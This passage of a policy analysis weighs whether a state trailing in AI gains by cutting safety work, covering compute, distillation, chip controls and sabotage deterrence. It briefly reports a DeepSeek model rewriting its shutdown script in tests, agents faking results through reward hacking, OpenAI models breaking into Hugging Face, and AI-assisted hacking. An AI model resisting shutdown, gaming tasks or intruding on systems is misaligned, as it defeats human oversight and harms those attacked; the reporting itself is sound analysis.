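- limits on automation, which keep AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) from doing AI research or running important systems without close supervision.

### What freed compute and staff are worth

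Suppose safety work uses a share *s* of a developer's compute. If the developer moves all of it to other work, the compute available for that work grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). A developer whose compute is growing anyway would have reached the same level a little later without the cut. If its compute doubles every nine months, the cut saves

9 × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) months.

| Share of compute freed | Compute for other work | Time saved |
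|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times as much | 4 days |
| 5% | 1.05 times | 20 days |
| 10% | 1.11 times | 6 weeks |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 3 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 9 months |
| 90% | 10 times | 30 months |

A laggard with a tenth of the leader's compute is 30 months behind on this measure, and would have to free 90% of its own compute from safety work to catch up. The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, which puts China about 25 months behind.

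How many months a cut saves depends on how fast the developer's compute grows. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending on compute at fourfold a year. If a developer's compute grew that fast, it would double every six months, and every figure in the last column would fall by a third. A laggard that can't buy many new chips grows more slowly, so the same cut saves it more time. If its compute doubled only every two years, freeing 20% would save almost eight months, but making up a tenfold shortage would take 80 months. At any growth rate, freeing 20% saves about a tenth of the time needed to make up a tenfold shortage, and freeing 1% saves less than half a percent.

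Extra compute may also speed up research less than proportionally. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. In his example, labs put 50% of their compute into making models more capable and 5% into safety. They take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. By his formula, moving all the safety compute into capabilities research would save about half a month. He chose these inputs for illustration, so the result is only a rough guide.

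Moving safety researchers to other work probably helps a laggard even less, because most AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. The exception is adapting models to Chinese-made chips. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) heard at an AI conference in Shanghai that this also takes up engineers' time at Chinese companies (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Former safety staff could help with that work, but only if a company had many of them.

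### What developers spend on safety

In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander roughly estimates what American safety bills would cost developers. The bills would make large developers publish safety policies and test whether their models could cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, do similar tests on budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same. He thinks training the next big model will cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1% to that cost.

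People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for the next round of rules. On these figures, a tenfold American lead in compute would shrink to about 9.8 times.

Alexander's figure for training looks too high for now. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI, and most of that won't go into one model. Epoch AI also found that final training runs are a small share of the compute that OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax use for research and development. If training a model costs less than Alexander thought, the tests are a larger share of its cost. But $25 million is still only 0.05% of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

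Alexander was estimating the cost of obeying certain rules, not what companies already spend on safety, for which the evidence is poor. Gan's 5% is an assumption. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently moved more than 100 technical employees from building stronger models to alignment and other safety projects, but we can't tell from that number what share of its staff or chips is devoted to safety.

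*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications instead. An AI model classified 378 posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, which has the stronger reputation for safety. But a short blog post counts as much as a year-long project, and a company may publish more about its products without doing less safety research.

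None of these figures comes from a company's accounts. If safety work's true share is between 1% and 5%, cutting all of it would save between a few days and three weeks. Even if the share were 20%, cutting it would save only three months, which is less than the four to eight months by which China's models lag.

### What tests and waiting cost

However, a state willing to skip delays, let AI agents do research with little supervision, or put unproven systems into military service might gain far more than it would from the freed compute alone. A six-week wait, for example, sets a developer back six weeks even if it uses little compute.

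Tests before release are the least promising of these delays to skip. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company held back its weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such a delay keeps the model from the public, but the developer can still use it to build the next one, unless it forbids itself to. A laggard that publishes its weights would also give its rivals the model two weeks sooner if it skipped the tests.

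Delaying training slows a developer more. On November 30, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. By the nine-month formula, six weeks is worth as much as a tenth of a developer's compute. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also paused some internal training to meet its safety standards.

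Such a pause probably slows a developer less than its length suggests. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic is continuing with smaller research projects. A developer that starts later also usually starts with more chips. The pause could get longer, though, because Amodei promised to extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as insisting in the same essay that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he evidently thinks the American lead can survive a six-week delay.

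But these delays are the leader's, so a laggard gains from them without cutting any of its own safety work. It also can't save time by cancelling a pause it never planned.

A much longer pause would change this. In Gan's example, a state that ignored a common rule while its rival obeyed it could gain more than four years, which no compute budget could match. So the temptation to skip waiting would be greatest if the leader slowed down a lot, and is fairly small for the few-week pauses that companies have taken.

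### Automated research and military use

Limits on automated research slow AI development only slightly today, but they could slow it much more if development speeds up. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new model help improve future ones. If each generation of models takes six months to build, the wait adds 8% to that time. If AI agents ever cut the time to one month, the same wait would add almost 50%.

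A laggard that let its agents work without such limits could therefore gain on a leader that kept them, but only if its agents were good enough and it had the chips to run them. AI agents use the same chips as experiments and customers, so a laggard short of compute can run fewer agents, and those agents are based on weaker models. If both sides dropped their limits, the leader would probably gain more and the gap would widen.

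No evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that looser limits on agents have helped Chinese companies catch up. The best-documented sources of their progress are distillation, smuggled or rented chips, and clever engineering. Looser limits could start to help as agents take over more of the research, so these two years may be a poor guide to 2028.

Early military use is the most plausible way for a laggard to save a lot of time. The US military's checks can take over a year. A state that skipped checks that slow could put its model into service before a rival that had finished a better one eight months earlier. Alexander describes a similar Chinese strategy, in which China accepts being a year or two behind in models and hopes to win by building them into robots, drones and missile targeting while the better American models are still answering questions in data centres.

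American practice in 2026 weakens this argument somewhat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which used to ban military uses, now all seek defence work. AI also played a prominent part in choosing targets in the American campaign against Iran. A laggard can't get far ahead by rushing AI into military service if the leader is already doing so.

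The American companies still keep some limits. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A government that could overrule such a refusal would put the company's models to use sooner.

But deploying a model early doesn't make the next model arrive sooner. Early deployment helps in a contest over who uses AI best, and it might help in a war. It would do little for a state that feared its rival was about to build a superintelligence, unless that state meant to strike before its rival finished.

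### Safety work that a laggard needs

Some safety work makes AI more useful, so cutting it could slow a laggard down. One example is work to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on a task without really doing it. A research agent that fakes a result wastes the computing time spent on it and may send later research in the wrong direction. A laggard can absorb fewer of these failures than a leader with seven times the compute. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that DeepSeek has worked on reducing reward hacking in its agents. DeepSeek had good commercial reasons to do this even if it was not concerned about disasters.

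The same goes for control. In late November, Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would let people turn it off. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time when it ran without the company's filters, and 12% with them. Such a system would be of little use to a general, or to a company that wanted to leave agents working overnight. Protection against outsiders hijacking an agent matters even more in a war, when the outsider is an enemy.

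Other safety measures do make AI less useful. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the site used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models made them refuse to help. The same refusals would hinder a military hacking unit. But a state can easily remove them for its own hackers, and doing so gives the hackers a better tool without speeding up anyone's AI research.

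Alexander argues that safety rules might even speed up the United States relative to China. Rules that make companies secure their models against escape also help protect them from Chinese spies, and small precautions now may prevent an accident that leads to much harsher regulation. The first benefit goes mostly to a leader, since a laggard that publishes its weights has less to steal. The second applies to both, because a government frightened by an accident at home might halt development for longer than any safety test would have taken.

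Nobody has measured how these effects add up. Cutting work on reliability and control would probably slow a laggard down once it relied on AI agents for research, and cutting other safety work would probably save it little time.

### How much Chinese developers have to cut

Chinese developers publish very little safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The companies published safety results specific to 31 of these models, and only nine had them by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. Many of the 857 were probably too weak to be dangerous, so the figures make Chinese practice look worse than it is for the few models that matter.

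In July, the Future of Life Institute published safety grades that a panel of seven experts had given nine AI companies. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and DeepSeek got an F. None of the three had published a safety framework, a document setting out which risks a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. The grades depend partly on what a company discloses, so a secretive company can score worse than its practices deserve.

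Chinese rules on the most advanced models don't make up the difference. They don't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and mostly rely on researchers to act ethically and report problems, according to an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese companies generally treat safety as a matter of obeying regulations, and that regulators care mainly about politically sensitive content. Several people told them that companies short of compute are more likely to cut corners, but those people had a reason to say so because they also wanted Washington to sell China more chips.

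Content checks may be the easiest thing for China to cut. A government in a hurry could waive them for models that only officials and researchers would use. That would save some staff time, but it would hardly be a gamble, because it wouldn't make an AI disaster more likely.

Safety practice in China became stricter in the second half of 2026. The AI regulator warned about loss of control, the national standards committee issued a new safety framework, and ByteDance set up a safety department. Officials have also begun to consider limits on agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report by the standards committee that includes measures to restrict what agents may do by themselves and to let people intervene. The report proposes eight new standards, most of them for the next year or two, so many of the limits that a reckless government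 might drop do not exist yet.

DeepSeek published its first risk policy on December 3. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, the company compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the best closed models:

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
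|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best closed models | Further risk analysis, stricter safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Committee approval, and evidence that the remaining risk is well short of the company's red lines |

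DeepSeek will test every model whose weights it plans to release without the filters that protect its online service. This is sensible, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters. But whether a model needs committee approval depends on what competitors have released, so a model that needs it today might not after a rival publishes a more dangerous one. The committee's regular members all come from inside the company.

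The policy is probably a small burden on DeepSeek while its models trail the best closed ones, because few of them will reach L3. The burden would be much larger if DeepSeek caught up and the committee had to hold back a model that could take the lead. Liu doubts that companies will reliably keep self-imposed safety promises once these conflict with their commercial interests.

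## What a laggard can do instead

Cutting safety work would probably save a laggard only weeks or months, and it has other ways to improve its position. It can copy the leader, give its models away, put weaker models to wider use, find more chips or try to hold the leader back. Most of these can't win the race, but they raise the value of a safe defeat, *d*, and so lower the risk the laggard should accept.

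### Copying the leader

Copying costs less than discovery because the copier can skip the experiments that failed. A rival can learn what worked from published papers, from people who change jobs and from the models themselves.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats this as diffusion that closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. The laggard's monthly progress is

own research + δ × gap,

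where δ is that fraction and the gap is the leader's capability minus the laggard's.

Suppose the leader advances 10 points a month and is 60 points ahead, which is six months of its progress. The laggard's own research adds 2 points a month, and if δ is 13.3%, diffusion adds another 8. The laggard then stays six months behind, even though its own research is a fifth as fast as the leader's.

If the leader stopped, the laggard would need about 12 months to catch up, not six, because diffusion fades as the gap closes. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the laggard's own research when the leader stops. Here *u* is 4, which gives 12.1 months.

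The laggard can't overtake a leader that keeps advancing faster than the laggard's own research. The gap instead settles at

(leader's speed − own research)/δ.

| Change to the example | Gap in the long run | Lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 points | 6 months |
| The leader goes twice as fast | 135 points | 6.8 months |
| The laggard's own research halves | 68 points | 6.8 months |
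| Diffusion halves | 120 points | 12 months |
| Diffusion stops | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Losing half its diffusion hurts this laggard far more than losing half its own research. But the equation treats the two as independent. A shortage of compute would slow both, because a laggard needs chips to use what it copies.

Gan's numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't measure China's position. In his full model, where AI speeds up AI research, δ is 10.6% and diffusion supplies 81% of the laggard's initial progress. He worked backwards to these figures from an assumed lag of six months and catch-up time of 12 months. In the simpler version, with the same catch-up time, diffusion's share would be 58% if the lag were eight months and 94% if it were four.

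The laggard does seem to have kept pace recently. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days after the first public closed model to reach a given score an open-weight model matched it. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. These figures come from a single index, and Chinese models have generally been further behind on broader tests.

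### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is the most direct way to copy a model's abilities, and American companies say Chinese developers do it on a huge scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

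By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It said one Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. But some of their dates conflict with when the models came out. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and other models. R1 came out early in 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August.

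Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, agrees that the campaigns are serious but doubts that they fully explain Chinese progress. He argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese companies have published real advances that American researchers recognise. These views are partly compatible, because a company needs good researchers and plenty of chips to turn millions of copied answers into a strong model.

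American companies have begun to make distillation harder. The agencies advised them to share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Anthropic has stopped customers of its newest models from editing the text around a model's recorded reasoning, which it describes as a common distillation technique. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

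A 90% cut in data may reduce what a laggard learns by less than 90%. Distillers still have the data they collected earlier, and they can choose their remaining questions more carefully. They can also buy other people's conversations with the models. Martindale (2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct attacks in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, only 64 days behind the frontier. It could have gathered its data before the new defences, so the next generation of Chinese models will be a better test of them.

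It is also uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation, as Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*. Senators had introduced a bill that month to deal with it. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

### Giving models away

If a laggard can't charge as much as the leader, it can give its models away. If a free model is good enough for most work, the leader has to cut prices or lose customers, and either way it has less money for chips. Lohn thinks Chinese companies are competing this way to get their models widely used, while American companies compete on capability. Wide use of Chinese models also weakens the leverage the United States would have as the world's main supplier.

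Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, according to Chan, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind the best Chinese one.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Investors therefore worry that AI models will become interchangeable and earn thin profits. By August, Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

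So far this hasn't left the leader short of money. Anthropic's revenue shows that many customers still pay for a better model. Chan reports that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years.

Releasing models for free also costs the laggard income and lets American companies use the models and study its methods. It creates a danger for everyone else too, because nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it is criticising, argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A laggard that publishes a dangerous model imposes much of the risk on other countries, as an insured bank imposes its losses on the insurer.

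### Using weaker models more widely

Quick adoption can make up for a lag in models. Suppose the laggard's models are six months behind the leader's, but its factories take 12 months to put a new model to use and the leader's take 24. The laggard's factories are then using models as good as those the leader had 18 months ago, while the leader's factories are using models from 24 months ago. The laggard is six months ahead in the models its factories use.

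Chan calls robots a key priority for Beijing. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion national venture fund. China also added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, so it's less likely than the United States to run short of power for data centres. American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the AI that controls robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to match Chinese manufacturing.

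In the armed forces, persistence may sometimes matter more than a model's quality. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who linked about 20 AI models to break into real targets. The attacker used ordinary tools, but the AI could keep trying different approaches until one worked. The models were Anthropic's, and Lohn thinks Chinese models are probably only slightly behind. He still considers a large AI boost to China's hacking more hypothetical than real.

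Adoption needs chips as well, because every factory, robot and hacking team needs compute to run its models. It also does nothing to stop a rival from building a superintelligence. Adoption therefore suits a government that expects a long contest, and China's published plans suggest that China expects one.

### Getting more compute

China can make chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad. Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of its AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Chan expects Huawei to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 of its own.

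Manufacturing is the bottleneck. Export controls bar Chinese chipmakers from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they print those circuits in several passes on older machines. This produces more faulty chips and makes each good one cost more. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Chinese chipmakers hope to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within a year or two. Even that fivefold increase would leave China far behind if Nvidia keeps growing as Epoch AI projects.

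Smuggling and renting bring in better chips sooner, but they depend on gaps that Washington can close. Lohn notes that Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips while the American agency responsible for tracking them has been short of money. He expects more bills that would require chips to report their location. Washington's November rules have already put pressure on renting.

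Chinese developers also get more from the chips they have. Many of their models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves computation. Others store numbers less precisely, although too little precision makes a model worse. Since the companies publish many of these methods, the leader can adopt them too and run them on more chips.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

A laggard can also try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would try to stop a rival from building a superintelligence. They propose turning this threat into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If every state expected its rivals to disable a bid for dominance, none would have much reason to make one. Rivals would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

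A credible threat of this kind would give a laggard some protection without requiring it to catch up. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to disable it.

Hendrycks and Khoja develop the proposal further in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), suggesting that states deter fully automated AI research in particular. States would discuss what they would not tolerate, agree on escalation steps and eventually inspect each other's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, doesn't depend on retaliation, because a successful attack removes the threat.

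Critics doubt that states could monitor their rivals' AI progress well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that poor information could lead to conflict, because a state might strike too early or discover a breakthrough too late. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years.

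Even accurate information might not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and his co-authors as arguing that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it. If so, the state risks almost no extra loss by continuing, and a bank's owners gamble because they face the same flat payoff. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still slow a determined state and push it towards less dangerous methods. That may be true, but it would achieve much less than deterrence.

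Others question whether rivals would carry out the threat. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when they are only months apart. They also doubt that governments would see the danger early enough to act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI projects become well protected against hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

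Hendrycks and Khoja respond that much of this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. But they also want governments to be more willing to accept sabotage as self-defence, which could encourage attacks that would otherwise seem too extreme.

For a laggard, an actual attack is another high-variance bet. It may bring the leader back level, achieve nothing or start a war. Suppose it succeeds 40% of the time, and that each side then has an even chance of winning the race. It therefore raises the laggard's chance of victory by 20 percentage points. If a war is as bad as an AI disaster, worth 0, the earlier condition for gambling gives these limits:

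| Value of a safe defeat | Largest chance of war worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.1 | any |

The beliefs that would lead a ruler to cut safety work would therefore also make sabotage attractive. If an outsider made it harder to cut safety work without changing those beliefs, the ruler might only gamble on sabotage instead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that rivals might think it worth risking nuclear war to prevent a threat to their sovereignty. But if the ruler valued a nuclear war at well below 0, all these limits would be much lower.

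The table also assumes that the laggard can still accept a safe defeat after a failed attack. Japan's 1941 attack convinced the Americans that they couldn't make a limited peace with it. A leader that survived sabotage might similarly become less willing to share power or technology, which would leave the laggard worse off than if it had never tried.

### When the alternatives run out

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing those rivals' best models. China has more alternatives than Russia, but two developments could take away the most useful ones.

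The frontier could start to move too fast for a laggard to copy. In the diffusion example, doubling the leader's speed increases the lag by less than a month but more than doubles the gap in capability. In Gan's 18-month scenario, progress speeds up so much that the second half of the gain in capability takes only about three months. A laggard still six months behind when the leader finished would have made less than half of that gain. It could copy the rest only if the leader didn't use its lead to stop it.

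The leader could also stop releasing its best models to keep the laggard from distilling them. If all diffusion stopped in the example, the lag would grow from six months to almost 16 within a year. The real effect would be smaller, because ideas would still spread through papers, former employees and espionage. But secrecy gives the laggard more reason to steal. Lohn notes that when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use, stealing it became China's only way to learn what it could do.

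Secrecy could also hide a widening gap from the laggard's ruler. Raschka's method compares a new model with the best public one, so a leader that stopped publishing would seem to be losing its lead even while pulling away. A ruler who trusted such comparisons would feel no need to gamble, but might then suddenly learn from spies or a demonstration that the gap had become enormous.

The laggard could still adopt AI and make its own chips, since neither depends on what the leader releases. These options would reassure a ruler who could accept second place, but they would be too slow for one who thought the winner would take everything. Unless the leader offered acceptable terms, that ruler would be left with theft, sabotage or a reckless attempt to catch up.

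## Whether chip export controls make a laggard more reckless

Chip export controls are meant to widen the gap between the leader and the laggard. A wider gap lowers the chance that a gamble would bring the laggard victory. But a laggard whose rival is holding it back may conclude that a safe defeat would be worth little, which makes gambling more attractive. Whether the controls make the laggard more reckless depends on which effect is larger.

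### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It then restricted chipmaking machines and the parts needed to build them, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes. In 2025 the Trump administration banned Nvidia's H20 chip in April, dropped a planned worldwide licensing system in May, and allowed the H20 again in July. That December it agreed to let approved Chinese buyers have the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The US tightened the rules again in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries,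 as Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The controls still allow large chip sales to China. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) revealed that officials had approved sales of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million requested. The records list these chips as approved but not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all of them arrived and each was about as powerful as an H100, they would increase China's end-of-2025 compute by more than 40%.

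### The argument for a wide lead

Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, told Mallaby in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible over China in AI". He says a country a few months behind can make up for it by putting AI to use faster, but a country 18 to 24 months behind cannot.

McGuire expects the controls to have more effect over time, because each generation of models needs more chips. By his estimate, Huawei's best AI chip is about a fifth as good as Nvidia's, and Huawei's own plans imply that it will be about a seventeenth as good in two years. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

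Dario Amodei's 2024 plan for a group of democracies applies more directly to gambling. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, quotes his hope that a clear lead would leave the democracies' adversaries "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". If that worked, a gamble would be less likely to succeed and a safe defeat would be more valuable, though perhaps not to the adversaries' rulers.

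A wide lead would also give the leader time for safety work. Most of the race models with a single prize predict that a leader becomes more careful as its lead grows, but a real leader could spend the time on other things. The Cairo Review notes that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

Critics reply that the controls haven't produced a wide lead in models. According to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, but by July 2026 it had seemingly shrunk to weeks. Broader tests suggest a lead of four to eight months.

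McGuire answers that Chinese companies say they are short of compute, and that their models would be better if they had more. He is probably right, but this shows only that the controls slow China down, not that they can create a gap too wide for a gamble to close.

### The argument against cornering Beijing

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, warn that if Beijing came to see American AI leadership as a threat to the Party's rule, its reactions could "range from cutting corners on safety to declaring war". China might bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, attack weak points in the chip supply, or merge its AI industry into one national champion. It could also build a giant data centre much faster than the United States could.

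Brundage and Werner think chip export controls have slowed China but only postponed the day when it has very powerful AI. They don't claim that denying China chips is enough to make it more reckless, and they worry more about what the United States appears to want its lead for. A lead that seems meant for military supremacy, or for stirring up dissent inside China, would alarm the Chinese Communist Party much more than one meant for economic growth.

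The Cairo Review is more critical of the controls themselves. It argues that as companies approach AGI, neither government will know how close the other is, and that this uncertainty could prompt an attack on data centres. It also says Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were nearing AGI with chips made there. Mallaby argues that by treating China as the enemy in 2022, the United States may have lost a partner in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

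McGuire doubts that this partner existed. He says the Chinese government thinks the United States used arms control to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He also points out that rivals can cooperate on narrow matters while competing hard. The United States and the Soviet Union quietly worked together on locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code.

China's behaviour so far gives some support to the defenders of the controls. Brundage and Werner wrote in April 2025 that the Party didn't yet seem to see AI as a matter of its own survival. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy H200s also suggests this. But Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, so we can't infer much from this about how Beijing would react to a gap of two years.

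Some people with the same fear favor the opposite policy, which is to sell China enough chips to keep the American lead modest so that Beijing doesn't panic. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, calls this "too 4D chess for me". He adds that anyone who believes it can't also oppose safety rules because they would shrink the lead. Some of his opponents are therefore inconsistent, but that doesn't show that a wide lead is safe.

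### The argument that controls build up China's chip industry

A third group thinks the controls mainly make China better at doing without American chips. The Cairo Review reports that former Google head Eric Schmidt now basically admits that the controls have been "an accelerant to China’s technology advances in AI". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese companies adapt by making their algorithms more efficient, and predicts that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Huawei's founder told Mallaby that a data centre can make up for weaker chips by combining more of them.

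Alexander replies that China has long wanted to avoid depending on foreign technology and would build a chip industry anyway. If Americans sell chips to the Chinese, "they’ll both use our chips and develop their own". He also argued in 2025 that Chinese models used compute no more efficiently than American ones. McGuire accepts that combining chips helps, but says Huawei can't make enough of them.

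Both sides may be partly right, since losing a supplier gives a country a strong reason to replace it, even if it already planned to. Timing matters more for recklessness. A ruler who expects plenty of domestic chips has a reason to wait instead of gambling. But according to Alexander, Chinese planners expect to take ten years to catch up in chips, which is too slow for a ruler who thinks someone will build a superintelligence in three.

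### Combining the gap with the value of a safe defeat

The table compares the two effects of the controls by applying the condition for gambling to the finishing-date example, with its spreads of 3 and 9 months. For each value of a safe defeat, *d*, it gives the largest added chance of disaster worth accepting. "Any" means the laggard should gamble however likely a disaster is.

| Expected lag | Gain in the chance of winning | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.3 | *d* = 0.1 |
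|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 23 points | 2.6% | 23% | 54% | any |
| 12 months | 9 points | 1.0% | 9% | 21% | 82% |
| 18 months | 2.3 points | 0.3% | 2.3% | 5% | 20% |
| 24 months | 0.4 points | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 3% |

Some of these limits are higher than in the original finishing-date table, because there a disaster could also wipe out a win.

Suppose that controls push a laggard from 6 months behind to 24, and also lower its *d* from 0.5 to 0.1. The risk it should accept falls from 23% to about 3%, because the wider gap more than offsets its greater fear of defeat.

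If the same policy lowers *d* but leaves the gap at 6 months, the laggard should take almost any gamble. The gap has to reach about 18 months to cancel a fall in *d* from 0.5 to 0.1, and about 12 months to cancel a fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

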